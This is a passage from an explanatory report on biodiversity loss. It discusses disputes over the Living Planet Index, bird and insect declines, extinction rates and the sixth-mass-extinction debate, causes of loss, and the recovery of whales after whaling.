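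Toszogyova and colleagues do not conclude that vertebrates are doing fine. Farmers may have cleared many habitats before anyone counted the animals there, and those losses are missing from the database. Many monitored populations also live in reserves; in the 2017 data, 63% of the land sites were in protected areas, compared with an expected 13%. Other biases exaggerate declines, because ecologists tend to start counting where a species is already well established, or choose a species because it is threatened. Nobody knows whether the biases that hide declines are larger than those that exaggerate them.

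### The index makers' replies

McRae's team removed the viper population from the index in 2020. Toszogyova's group acknowledge this but say that single populations still represent whole groups elsewhere. McRae's team gave a more general answer by starting the index later, using the 2024 data. The average decline was 2.5% a year from 1970, 2.7% from 1980, 2.8% from 1990 and 2.5% from 2000. These similar rates are convincing evidence that sparse data from the 1970s are not driving the result. Starting later doesn't address short records or zeros, which affect every decade.

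McRae and colleagues argue that some zeros are real local extinctions, which an index of decline should include. About half of the records with zeros have them at the beginning or end, and removing those zeros changes the index more than removing the ones in the middle. A zero at the end of a record is the most likely to be a real disappearance, but it is also where the arbitrary 1% has the most effect.

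Their main objection is to discarding short records. Combined with the treatment of zeros, this would remove 79% of the land populations in the Neotropics (South and Central America) but only 18% of those in the Palearctic. It would also exclude evidence such as a study of 42 species of African birds of prey that compares surveys 20 to 40 years apart. They cite research in which shortened bird records usually showed the same direction of change as the full ones. That supports using short records to tell whether a population is falling, but Toszogyova's criticism is about how large the falls appear.

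McRae's team also found that Toszogyova's group had switched off the tenfold cap, kept overlapping records of the same animals, and split records at any zero in the middle, which created more short records to discard. They reran the calculation up to 2016 on nearly the same data.

| Treatment of the data | Decline, 1970–2016 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 63% |
| Zeros treated as missing | 39% |
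| Zeros treated as missing and records with fewer than five counts removed, with the cap | 29% |
| Toszogyova's full set of changes, without the cap | 16% |

Correcting the steps they objected to raises the decline from 16% to 29%, still less than half the published figure. The rest of the gap comes from real disagreements about how to treat zeros and short records, and no complete set of counts exists to check either side. All of these figures use the weights, and without them some versions show an increase.

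The range in the table is far wider than the confidence limits around the published index. It seems fair to treat 73% as the result of one defensible set of choices, and it is probably towards the high end for the populations in the database. It could still be too low for the world's vertebrates as a whole, because many habitats were cleared without ever being monitored.

*Synthesis of Population Trends Reveals Seascape‐Wide Reorganisation of Biodiversity*, which covers one stretch of sea, also gives reason for caution about short records. It analysed 3,058 population trends in organisms from microscopic algae to birds. Most had no clear direction, but 737 were falling at the end of monitoring and 459 were rising. When the researchers gave more weight to longer records, rises and falls were about even.

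The debate has not yet changed the index. In a reply revised in March 2026, McRae's team still plan to keep the existing method while they test alternatives, such as treating a count of zero differently depending on where it falls in a record. *Navigating methodological decisions*, a study of the Canadian version of the index, finds no clear consensus on the best methods.

WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) argues that other indicators, including extinction risk and the Biodiversity Intactness Index, also show decline. They do, but they measure different things, so their agreement on the direction is not evidence for the size of the decline in wild populations.

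### Bird surveys and numbers lost

Unlike the LPI, bird surveys can show how many animals have been lost. In North America, volunteers have driven set routes every breeding season since 1966, stopping 50 times per route to count all the birds they see or hear in three minutes. In 2019 the ornithologist Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues combined this survey and several others with estimates of each species' current population. If a species has 10 million birds today and its counts have halved since 1970, it had about 20 million then and has lost 10 million.

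Across 529 species, the team estimated a net loss of 2.9 billion birds since 1970, or 29%. Grassland bird numbers fell by more than half, while duck and goose numbers rose. Just over half of the species declined, a similar share to that in the Living Planet Index.

The percentage lost is more certain than the number of birds lost. To turn roadside counts into population sizes, researchers must assume how far away an observer can detect each species. If all the present-day population estimates were 50% too high, the true loss would be 1.9 billion birds, but still 29%. Roadside routes also miss much of the far north. Weather radar provides an independent check by detecting birds that migrate at night. The mass of birds it recorded passing over the United States in spring fell by about 14% between 2007 and 2017.

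Fiona Burns and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the number of breeding birds in the European Union had fallen by 17% to 19% since 1980, a loss of roughly 600 million birds. House sparrows accounted for about 250 million of these. Common species dominate any such total, and the sparrow became common by living alongside people. Part of the loss is therefore a decline in animals that had benefited from older kinds of farms and towns.

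The LPI's 2024 edition put North America's decline at 39%, with limits of 14% and 57%. The 29% loss of birds falls within that range, although the LPI averages rates of change for all vertebrates and the bird figure is based on the total number of individual birds. The LPI shows relatively mild declines in both regions with good bird surveys, so those surveys cannot confirm the steep falls it reports for Latin America (95%) and Africa (80%).

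### Insect monitoring

The LPI still covers only vertebrates, although ZSL's database now includes butterflies. Evidence on insects is much thinner, and a few dramatic results have shaped public opinion. In 2017 Caspar Hallmann and colleagues reported that the weight of flying insects caught in traps in German nature reserves had fallen by 76% over 27 years. Volunteers trapped insects at 63 sites, but they sampled most sites in only one year, so the result relies heavily on comparisons between different places. Leung and colleagues also mention an "insect Armageddon" based on data that the original collectors disputed.

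In 2020 Roel van Klink and colleagues combined 166 long-term surveys from 1,676 sites. They estimated that land insects had declined by about 9% per decade, or about 25% over 30 years, and that freshwater insects had increased by about 11% per decade. Marion Desquilbet and colleagues criticised the choice of data, particularly for the freshwater increase. Most of the surveys were in Europe and North America, so the results provide very little evidence about the tropics, where most insect species live.

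Butterflies are the best-counted insects. In 2025 Collin Edwards and colleagues combined about 76,000 surveys from the United States and found that total butterfly numbers fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020, or more than 1% a year. That is much slower than the decline in the German reserves. The evidence seems to establish a substantial decline of butterflies in the United States, but not a worldwide collapse of insects.

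### Findings that hold under every method

The size of the average decline in vertebrate populations depends on the method, and some combinations of choices produce an increase instead. The ranking of habitats varies less. The table compares four versions of the index, which differ in data, end date and method.

| | Fresh water | Land | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 edition | −85% | −69% | −59% |
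| 1970–2012, with weights | −81% | −38% | −36% |
| 1970–2012, without weights | −46% | −15% | +12% |
| Toszogyova and colleagues, zeros removed | −63% | −29% | −47% |

Freshwater populations have declined most in every version, by an average of nearly half even in the mildest. Two of the three combinations that Leung's group found to be clearly declining were also in fresh water.

The near-even split between shrinking populations and the rest is also fairly reliable, because calculating it requires no weights, chaining or special number for zeros. The direction of a trend can still be wrong when the record is short, but errors that are equally likely either way do not exaggerate declines in the split as they do in the average. The split is a better starting point than the 73% for estimating how often wild populations have declined since 1970. It applies to monitored populations, many of them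 in reserves, and a population counts as declining whether it has lost 6% or 99%.

Steep declines are also more common in tropical regions, especially the Indo-Pacific, while many temperate populations are stable or growing. Timing may explain part of this contrast. Europeans and North Americans had cleared much of their land and killed off many of their large animals well before 1970, so their wildlife started from a lower level.

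## Records of species extinctions since 1500

Extinctions are much rarer than population declines. Most of the shrinking populations in the Living Planet Index belong to species that still exist, and the Red List records about a thousand extinctions since 1500, out of roughly two million named species. Researchers agree that the true number is higher, and much of the debate about extinction is over how much higher.

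### From last sighting to listing

Assessors list a species as Extinct only after exhaustive searches, so the listing usually comes long after the last animal has died. IUCN added 15 animals to the category in July 2026, and Artensterben's *2026* (2026) reports that most of them had disappeared decades earlier. One was a moth from the Azores known from a single specimen of 1903. Another was the brush-tailed bettong, a small Australian marsupial that probably died out in the 1920s. A Romanian hot-spring snail was listed sooner after it died out. Its lake dried up in 2014 because people had pumped out the groundwater, and the last captive snail died in 2016, ten years before the listing.

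Taxonomy causes some of the delay. Biologists first described the little bettong in 2025, from bones and mummified remains, and IUCN listed it as extinct a year later. Down To Earth's *SOE 2026 extinction tracker* gives similar cases from 2025, when IUCN listed three Australian bandicoots as extinct at their first assessment.

Assessors have good reason to be cautious about declaring a species extinct, since a mistaken listing can end efforts to protect it. A Californian fly on the extinct list reappeared in 2023 and, according to Discover Magazine, the Lord Howe stick insect did so in 2001 after nearly a century. IUCN labels doubtful cases "possibly extinct". These now include the Galilean loach, a fish last recorded in 2008, whose only known lake dried up almost completely between 2016 and 2018.

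The evidence behind the listings also varies. Only about 45% of Red List entries for extinct species mention a search, according to a figure cited in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025).

### Extinctions by group

Assessors have covered only about 9% of named species, and by July 2026 they had classed 49,505 species as threatened. Wiens and Saban, two evolutionary ecologists, break down the extinct species by group, using a copy of the Red List from June 2024 that listed 989 species as Extinct or Extinct in the Wild. The species numbers below are calculated from their rounded percentages.

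| | Extinct species | Share of genera with any species assessed | Extinct share of those genera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snails and slugs | about 280 | 10% (all molluscs) | 0.77% (all molluscs) |
| Birds | about 170 | 100% | 1.6% |
| Vascular plants | about 170 | 32% (all plants) | 0.17% (all plants) |
| Ray-finned fishes | about 100 | 86% | 0.08% |
| Mammals | about 90 | 99% | 1.6% |
| All others | about 190 | 3% (arthropods) | 0.32% (arthropods) |

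Birds and mammals include only about 17,000 species but account for a quarter of recorded extinctions. This is partly because people have studied them more. *Q&A*, an overview of human effects on extinction, cites a survey of 2,700 conservation papers in which 69% concerned vertebrates and 11% invertebrates, although invertebrates have far more species.

Insects are the largest gap in the record. Assessors have covered at least one species in only 2,532 of 89,311 insect genera. This gap probably hides a great many extinctions, but the assessed insects are not a random sample. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera that have living species but whose only species on the Red List is extinct. Assessors seem to have picked out some insects because they had vanished. The extinct share of assessed insects could therefore be too high an estimate for all insects, even though the count of extinct insects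 is far too low.

Coverage is improving for some invertebrates. The IUCN published its first global assessment of freshwater mussels and snails in December 2026, and Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026) reports that 44% of them are threatened.

### Extinction rates on islands and elsewhere

A raw count says little without the number of species at risk and the time they were at risk for. Researchers therefore use extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY:

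E/MSY = extinctions ÷ (number of species × years) × 1,000,000

If one of 100 species dies out over 10,000 years, the rate is one extinction per million species-years (1 E/MSY), because 100 species times 10,000 years is a million species-years.

Land vertebrates are the best group for calculating an extinction rate because assessors have covered most of them. In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled data on 31,865 species of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians. The 236 extinctions among 7,569 island endemics over the 525 years since 1500 give a rate of 236 ÷ (7,569 × 525) × 1,000,000 = 59 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

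| | Species | Extinct since 1500 | Share extinct | E/MSY | Threatened today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island endemics | 7,569 | 236 | 3.12% | 59 | 34% |
| All other species | 24,296 | 72 | 0.30% | 6 | 19% |
| Total | 31,865 | 308 | 0.97% | 18 | 23% |

These rates are approximate. The calculation treats every species as if it had been observed since 1500, but scientists named most of them much later. If the average species had been observed for 200 years, and nobody could record an extinction before observation began, the overall rate would be 48 E/MSY instead of 18. That correction probably goes too far, since biologists have described some species, such as the little bettong, from remains after they died out. The calculation also leaves out species too poorly known to classify and species that are probably gone but not yet listed as extinct. For all these reasons, the true rate is higher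 than 18. A single average for five centuries also doesn't show whether the rate changed over that time.

The tenfold gap between islands and elsewhere is too large for such problems to explain. Island species have small ranges, and many evolved without ground predators, so they had few defences when people brought rats, cats and pigs. They also have no populations elsewhere, so a species dies out when its island population does. Amphibians are the only one of the four classes in which Zhang's group found no significant difference in risk between island endemics and other species.

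Estimates of the share of all recorded extinctions that occurred on islands range from about 65% to 75%. Matthews and colleagues give the higher figure for the Red List as a whole. Islands make up under 7% of the world's land and hold a little over a fifth of its species.

Australia is the main exception among the continents. It has lost more than 40 mammal species since European settlement, a higher proportion than any other continent, and Australian mammals probably make up a large part of the 72 non-island extinctions. Introduced cats and foxes were among the main causes, as introduced predators were on many islands. Australia's small marsupials had never encountered foxes before.

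### The background rate

The background rate is the rate at which species would die out without human influence. The simplest way to estimate it is from how long species last in the fossil record. If a typical species lasts a million years, one in every million should die out each year, which is 1 extinction per million species-years (E/MSY). If it lasts ten million years, the rate is 0.1 E/MSY. *Q&A* gives 1 to 10 million years as the usual range for how long a species lasts.

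Fossils are an awkward basis for estimating species extinction rates. Palaeontologists can often identify the genus of a bone or shell but not the species, and a genus survives until its last species has gone. Rates for genera therefore understate rates for species, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. Common, widespread species are also over-represented in the fossil record, and they tend to last longer. According to an estimate cited by Hatfield, Allen and colleagues in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, nearly 30% of today's four-limbed vertebrates live in places where they have little chance of fossilising. A future palaeontologist would miss between 66% and 98% of the current losses.

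In 2015 Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues added evidence from the family trees of living species, which biologists build from DNA and use to estimate how fast lineages have split. If lineages split at a constant rate and none go extinct, the logarithm of their number rises in a straight line over time. With extinction, the line turns upward near the present, because the newest lineages include many that have not yet had time to die out. The size of this upturn gives only a rough estimate of the extinction rate, because a recent burst of new species produces a similar upturn. Combining the trees with fossil data, de Vos's group estimated a rate of about 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

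Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues used a background rate of 2 E/MSY in the same year. They deliberately chose a high figure to avoid accusations of exaggeration. Their figure is close to the 1.8 E/MSY that Barnosky and colleagues had calculated for fossil mammals in 2011. Using 0.1 instead of 2 makes the ratio of the recent extinction rate to the background rate twenty times larger, as the rates from Zhang's data show.

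| | Multiple of a 0.1 E/MSY background | Multiple of a 2 E/MSY background |
|---|---|---|
| Island endemics (59 E/MSY) | 590 | 30 |
| All land vertebrates (18 E/MSY) | 180 | 9 |
| Species not confined to islands (6 E/MSY) | 60 | 3 |

The modern rate also varies between studies. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* takes the often-quoted multiple of 1,000 from Stuart Pimm and colleagues, who compared a modern rate of about 100 E/MSY with a background rate of 0.1. Pimm's group counted each species' years from the date scientists described it, which raises the rate. Ceballos's group got multiples of up to 100 for vertebrates even with their high background rate, partly because they counted only the years since 1900 and included possibly extinct species. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites a rate of 18 to 26 E/MSY for plants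 and of 150 to 260 for species in general. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, a preprint from April 2026, gives multiples from 20 to 8,343.

Comparing a few centuries to millions of years can also mislead because extinctions come in bursts, and a long interval averages the bursts with the quiet times between them. If a group of 10,000 species loses 1,000 of them in one millennium and none in the other 999,000 years of a million-year interval, its average rate is about 0.1 E/MSY, which would look ordinary in the fossil record. The rate measured during the bad millennium alone would be about 100. Barnosky's group showed the same effect in real data. Their highest rates for mammals over the past thousand years ranged from 24 E/MSY, measured over a thousand years, to 693, measured over a single year.

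This weakens the large multiples but doesn't explain away the modern losses. In the invented group, a century picked at random would fall in the bad millennium only once in a thousand tries. The modern losses also have an obvious cause, often documented species by species. All five experts whom Popular Science consulted on terminology for *Are we in a sixth mass extinction?* accepted that current rates are far above background. That seems right, and for island vertebrates it holds with any background rate in use. A specific multiple such as 1,000 is much less certain. For vertebrates on continents, the recorded rate since 1500 is only about three times the highest background estimate.

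### The dispute over a sixth mass extinction

Palaeontologists usually recognise five mass extinctions in the past 540 million years. The last was 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact ended the age of the dinosaurs and about 76% of species died out. A common test for a mass extinction is the loss of at least 75% of species in less than two million years. Recorded losses since 1500 are around 1% even among land vertebrates, so those who call the present episode a mass extinction claim only that one is under way.

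In 2023, Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich counted 73 genera of land vertebrates lost since 1500 and estimated the rate of loss at 35 times that of the previous million years. They described the losses as accelerating and as a threat to civilisation.

Wiens and Saban answered two years later by extending the count to all plants and animals on the Red List. They found 102 extinct genera, 90 of animals and 12 of plants, or 0.45% of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species. Of the extinct genera, 76% lived only on islands, and most of the others lived in fresh water. At least 79 had contained only one species. Ten families and two orders also went extinct, all of them birds or mammals confined to islands.

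Wiens and Saban list 62 extinct genera of land vertebrates and Ceballos and Ehrlich list 73, partly because Wiens and Saban removed genera that still have a living species. The two teams disagree more about how the extinction rate has changed over time. Ceballos and Ehrlich plotted the running total of extinctions, which can never fall. If a group loses 10 genera in one century, 20 in the next and 5 in the third, the running total climbs from 10 to 30 to 35, even though the rate fell by three quarters in the third century. Wiens and Saban instead counted losses per period. They found that losses were highest in the twentieth century, but that the worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and that the rate has declined since.

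A delay in listing would produce a false decline of this kind, so Wiens and Saban added the 37 genera that IUCN considers possibly extinct. On their own, these peak in the 1960s. When the two lists are combined, the same three early decades are still the worst, though some decades since 1960 come fairly close. The slowdown therefore looks real for well-studied groups, but is probably less steep than it appears from the official list.

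A fall in the extinction rate need not mean that wild species have become safer. Conservation has prevented some extinctions of birds and mammals. Wiens and Saban also suggest that the most vulnerable genera died out first, leaving more resilient ones. For example, once an island's flightless birds have all died out, they can't add to later extinction counts.

Because both teams used genera, their results depend partly on how taxonomists grouped the species. Birds have on average 4.6 species per genus and amphibians 14.5, so the same number of lost species will wipe out more genera of birds. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte 2025) describes a follow-up in which Saban and Wiens avoided this problem by analyzing extinct species instead, 912 in all. The total is lower than 989 presumably because it leaves out species that survive in captivity.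 Extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates again peaked about a century ago.

Saban and Wiens also compared past extinctions with present threats, and found that a group's past losses were a poor guide to its current risk. Introduced species caused most of the island extinctions, whereas habitat loss is now the main threat. Similarly, in Zhang's data, island endemics make up 77% of the extinct land vertebrates but only about 35% of the threatened ones. Nearly 4,700 of the roughly 7,300 threatened species live at least partly on continents, and if those species start to die out, the record since 1500 will have been a poor predictor of later extinctions.

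### Unrecorded extinctions

The most serious objection to Wiens and Saban comes from people who study molluscs. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) argue that the Red List is so biased against invertebrates that its totals are close to meaningless for life as a whole. They estimate that 150,000 to 260,000 species, or 7.5% to 13% of all known species, have died out since 1500. Over two million species and 500 years, that is 150 to 260 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

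The estimate is based on land snails, which leave shells behind and which specialists know unusually well. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers took a random sample of the world's land snails and judged which of them still existed. From the share that had gone extinct, they estimated that about 7% of all species might be extinct. Random sampling avoids the selection bias of the Red List, which relies on the species that IUCN has happened to assess.

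The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates from land snails to all other species. Many land snails live on a single island or hillside, and introduced predators have devastated them in places such as Hawaii. Cowie and his co-authors call the extrapolation bold. Their range is 8 to 13 times the recorded loss among land vertebrates, and more than twice the recorded loss among vertebrates confined to islands. If it is right, the average beetle or flowering plant has fared considerably worse than the average island bird, lizard or mammal. This is possible, since some insects live on one plant in one valley, but plants are reasonably well assessed and their recorded losses are low. The true figure for all species is probably well above the Red List's and well below 7.5%.

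In 2025 the exchange became an argument about whether to divide extinctions by the number of species assessed or the number named. In Cowie's example, about 300 molluscs are known to be extinct, which is 5% of the about 6,000 evaluated but 0.4% of the roughly 80,000 named. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine objected that Wiens and Saban had used the larger denominator in an earlier opinion article, which in effect counts every unassessed species as a survivor. The criticism is fair, but in their study of genera Wiens and Saban divided by assessed genera and still found losses of 0.77% for molluscs and under 0.5% for most other large groups. If unassessed insect genera have died out at the same rate as assessed ones, about 139 more are extinct, but the proportion is still 0.16%.

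Cowie also argued that playing down a mass extinction helps people who would happily let it happen. Wiens and Saban titled their reply *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*. Neither the argument nor the title is evidence of how many snail species have died out.

### Disagreements about the term

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Ceballos told Science News, for *A sixth mass extinction?*, that the criticism was largely semantic, and Ehrlich said that counting extinct species misses the point when insects survive only in small remnants. Ehrlich is describing population declines rather than extinctions, and the evidence for declines is different and, for insects, much thinner. Wiens considers avoiding a mass extinction a weak goal and would prefer no extinctions at all.

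The 75% threshold is a convention. Hatfield and colleagues note that only three of the "big five" stand out by the size of the losses alone, and that one analysis found at least 18 intervals that could qualify as mass extinctions. To compare human-caused losses with other events, they start about 130,000 years ago instead of in 1500. Since then, 11% of mammal genera have disappeared from the wild, compared with the 1.6% that Wiens and Saban count since 1500. Hatfield and colleagues conclude from the longer baseline that the present episode falls far short of the asteroid impact but has probably surpassed most other extinction events of the past 66 million years. The possible exception is a period of global cooling about 34 million years ago.

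*We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* argues that people can confirm a mass extinction only after it has happened, so present rates cannot prove that one is in progress. Species that die out before anyone names them are never counted. The paper's simulations vary the extinction rate, the total number of living species and the rate at which biologists describe new ones. In 49% of them, observers would fail to recognise a mass extinction while it was happening.

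The main disputes about the data are over how many invertebrates have gone extinct unrecorded and whether losses have slowed. A few per cent of species have been lost so far, and whether to call this the start of a mass extinction depends on what one expects to happen next.

### Projections of future extinctions

One old method estimates extinctions from habitat loss. Larger areas contain more species, and ecologists often describe this with the formula S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants fitted to data. A typical value of z is about 0.25. If habitat shrinks to a fraction of its former area, the formula predicts that the share of species remaining is that fraction raised to the power z.

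The sedge deer's wet grassland has shrunk to 45% of its original area. With the exponent z at 0.25, the species-area formula predicts the eventual loss of 18% of the species that live only there, since 0.45^0.25 = 0.82. The predicted loss is 11% with z at 0.15 and 24% with z at 0.35.

The method assumes that species disappear as habitat shrinks in the same way that they accumulate as ecologists survey larger areas. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed in 2011 that this generally exaggerates the losses. Ecologists need to find only one member of a species to record it, but clearing has to remove every member to wipe it out, which usually takes a larger area. The method also assumes that no species can live on cleared land, though some can live on farmland. However, it leaves out hunting and introduced predators, which account for much of the extinction record, and this omission lowers its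 estimates.

Predictions based on habitat loss have usually exceeded the number of extinctions observed. Ecologists often explain the difference as extinction debt, the extinctions still to come from past damage. Suppose a grassland had 100 species found nowhere else, and past damage doomed 18 of them. If 5 have died out so far, the debt is 13. If half of the remaining doomed species die out every 50 years, about 6 or 7 more will disappear in the next 50 years and about 3 in the 50 after that, even with no further habitat loss.

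Such delays certainly occur, particularly among long-lived plants and animals in small fragments of habitat. But it is hard to test whether they explain why fewer extinctions have been observed than predicted. If a forecast predicts 18 extinctions and only 5 have been observed, the other 13 species may be doomed, or the forecast may have been too high. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by monitoring the species for a long time, and in the meantime people may restore habitat and prevent some of the delayed extinctions.

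Estimates based on counts of threatened species rely on assessors' judgements of each species instead of the formula. In 2011 Barnosky and colleagues estimated how long it would take to lose 75% of amphibians, birds and mammals. If every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, it would take about 240 to 540 years, depending on the group. If only the Critically Endangered species died out, over 500 years instead of a century, and losses continued at that slower pace, it would take 4,450 to 11,330 years.

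The same calculation for Zhang's land vertebrates gives very different results depending on the assumed extinction rate. At the average recorded pace since 1500, losing 75% of them would take about 40,000 years. If all the threatened species disappeared in the next century and that pace continued, it would take about 320 years. The 2026 preprint's range of 2,604 to 34,808 years similarly depends on assumed annual losses of 0.053% to 0.004% of the remaining species.

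The fast scenarios look implausible as forecasts. IUCN's criterion for Vulnerable, the lowest of the three threatened categories, is a 10% chance of extinction within a hundred years, so most Vulnerable species should survive the century if the assessments are right. Wiens and Saban also object that the threatened species would run out. Losing all of Zhang's threatened land vertebrates would bring total losses to about 24%. The other 51 percentage points needed to reach 75% would have to come from species that assessors do not now consider threatened, and that would require new dangers or the collapse of whole ecosystems.

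Movement between threat categories gives some warning of extinctions, but it has been unreliable. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* describes many birds that moved from Near Threatened to Critically Endangered between 1988 and 2016, and suggests that bird extinctions were about to rise sharply. About 13.5% of bird species were threatened by 2016, compared with 11.5% in the 2025 update. Better information about some species may account for part of the drop, and more than half of bird species are still declining, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025).

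Climate change is the largest unknown because it has played such a small part in recorded extinctions. Hatfield's group counts at least 41 species that climate change helped drive extinct, or extinct in the wild. They also cite a 2015 synthesis of published forecasts, which predicted that 8.5% of species would die out with 3°C of warming and 16% with 4.3°C. Wiens, the best-known sceptic of a sixth mass extinction, told Science News that climate change could plausibly eliminate 30% or 40% of all species within a century.

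## Evidence on causes and recoveries

Climate change has played little part in recorded extinctions, but it is already the leading cause of changes to which species live at a site. The ranking of human causes depends on the kind of loss and the period.

### Leading causes by kind of loss

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, made the broadest comparison of causes. From 45,162 search results, they selected 163 studies that compared at least two of five causes: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation (such as hunting, fishing and logging), pollution, climate change and invasive species. They left out studies of a single cause because researchers study climate change most often, which alone could make it look like the most important cause.

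The method ranks causes but does not estimate how much of a decline each one caused. If a study ranks land use above hunting and hunting above pollution, the team splits that ranking into three comparisons: land use with hunting, land use with pollution, and hunting with pollution. The higher-ranked cause in each comparison gets one point and the lower gets none, while tied causes get half a point each. Comparisons that cover larger areas or rarely studied measures of biodiversity get more weight. Each cause's final score ranges from 0, if it ranked lower in every comparison, to 4, if it ranked higher in every one.

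Changes in land and sea use scored 2.83, direct exploitation 2.46, pollution 1.91, climate change 1.53 and invasive species 1.27. The difference between the top two is not statistically significant. The table shows how the order changes with the kind of loss. Its last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Jaureguiberry's group.

| Kind of loss | Leading cause | Next |
|---|---|---|
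| Changes in populations | Land and sea use | Direct exploitation |
| Changes in which species are present | Climate change | Land and sea use |
| All measures, on land | Land use | Direct exploitation |
| All measures, in fresh water | Land and water use | Pollution |
| All measures, at sea | Direct exploitation | Climate change |
| Past extinctions of island vertebrates | Invasive species and overexploitation | |

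Invasive species have the lowest overall score but are a leading cause of island extinctions. The score is probably low mainly because half of the data series in the synthesis began in 1983 or later, after rats and cats had already wiped out many of the most vulnerable island species.

A ranking also doesn't show how large each effect is, because a comparison of causes is scored the same whether the larger one is responsible for 51% of a decline or 99%. In nearly 30% of the comparisons, the cause ranked lower overall had the larger effect. Direct exploitation may rank too high for populations, since researchers often monitor a species because people hunt or fish it.

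The hardest problem is that causes can work together. Suppose draining alone would have reduced the sedge deer population by 20% and hunting alone by 30%, but hunters also used the new farm roads, so the two together reduced it by 80%. The extra 30 points can't be attributed to either cause alone. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* describes a real case from Hawaii, where introduced pigs altered the habitat in ways that helped introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes infected native birds with malaria and pox. Jaureguiberry and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand such interactions well.

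### Traits of losing and gaining species

Zhang's group found that the most consistent predictors of high extinction risk among vertebrates that live only on islands were a small range and dependence on few types of habitat. This result is partly circular, because a small range is one of the Red List's criteria for classing a species as threatened. When the team excluded species listed for their small range, both patterns remained, though the habitat pattern was weak in mammals.

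Larger birds, mammals and reptiles were also at higher risk, which fits the size bias in the fossil record, but larger island amphibians were not. Slow breeding probably explains much of the danger to large animals, although the team lacked the data on generation length to test this. If a population can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters take 10%, it halves in about 14 years. A population that can double in a year would easily withstand the same hunting.

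Inexperience with predators matters too. Where more invasive species had arrived, island birds and reptiles were at greater risk than the size of their range would predict. Many of them feed on or near the ground, within reach of rats and cats.

The few species that gained mostly serve people, travel with them or do well in the landscapes they make. Farmers multiplied cattle, pigs and sheep, ships carried rats to islands around the world, and white-tailed deer increased partly because people had killed their predators. Close relatives of these animals often did badly. Of 206 island species in the rat and mouse family, 70 are threatened.

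Large numbers of livestock are not evidence that the animals live well. If a farmer doubles the number of hens in a shed, each hen has half the space. Farmers also decide how long the animals live, and typically slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old. The numbers also depend on the animals staying useful to people. The United States had far fewer horses after tractors and cars replaced them.

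### Whales after commercial whaling

The end of most commercial whaling is the clearest case of people removing a pressure, since one activity had caused most of the fall in whale biomass. Zerbini, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation*, reconstructed the numbers of humpback whales in the western South Atlantic, using a model that moves forward a year at a time:

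next year's whales = N + N × r × [1 − (N ÷ K)^2.39] − catch × loss factor

N is the current number of whales, K is the number the habitat can support, and r is the fastest rate at which they can increase. The loss factor accounts for whales that whalers struck but never landed. It adds 71% to catches before the twentieth century and about 2% to most later ones.

Suppose K is 27,000, r is 8% a year and 10,000 whales are left. The population grows by about 725 in a year, so if modern whalers land 2,000 that year, about 8,700 remain. The team ran the model with many combinations of values and favoured those that best matched recent surveys.

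One assessment puts the number of these humpbacks at nearly 27,000 in 1830 and 450 in the mid-1950s, and the current population at 93% of its original size (95% interval 73% to 100%). An earlier assessment put it at only about 30% in the mid-2000s. Some of the difference is real growth since then, but the earlier assessment also relied on a survey from a fast-moving aeroplane that probably missed many whales.

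Other whales have recovered much less. In the table, 240,000 blue whales is a commonly used estimate, and the latest number of right whales is calculated from the published percentage.

| Population | Before whaling | Latest estimate | Share of former number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western South Atlantic humpbacks | 27,000 | About 25,000 | 93% |
| Sperm whales, worldwide | 1,950,000 | 845,000 (2022) | 43% |
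| New Zealand southern right whales | 28,800–47,100 | Under 5,700 (2016) | Under 12% |
| Antarctic blue whales | About 240,000 | 1,817 (2018/19) | About 1% |

The sperm whale figures come from *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales* (Whitehead and Shin, 2022). The right whale figures come from *An integrated approach to historical population assessment of the great whales*, which estimates that only 30 to 40 mature females survived in the early twentieth century.

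The count of 1,817 blue whales comes from *Capture-recapture estimates of Antarctic blue whale abundance and population growth rate* (Olson, Kinzey and colleagues, 2025). It is very uncertain (714 to 4,624) and may be too low. Other estimates put the share nearer 3%. The population is growing by about 10% a year, but at that rate it would still need about 50 years to reach 240,000.

A population may stop growing before it regains its former size, because the carrying capacity (K in the model) can change. *Bellwethers of change* estimates that the number of humpbacks in the North Pacific nearly doubled from 16,875 in 2002 to 33,488 in 2012, then fell by about a fifth to 26,662 by 2021. It links the fall to a loss of prey, which the marine heatwave of 2014 to 2016 appears to have made worse.

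Scarcity reduced humpback whaling long before legal restraint did. Whalers caught nearly 25,000 humpbacks around South Georgia between 1904 and 1916. By the end of the 1920s humpbacks were rare, and whalers took only dozens to a few hundred a year. Governments protected the species in the mid-1960s, about a decade after the population's estimated low point. Protection was probably still necessary for a full recovery, since some fleets went on killing whales illegally.

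### Large mammals in Europe and predators on islands

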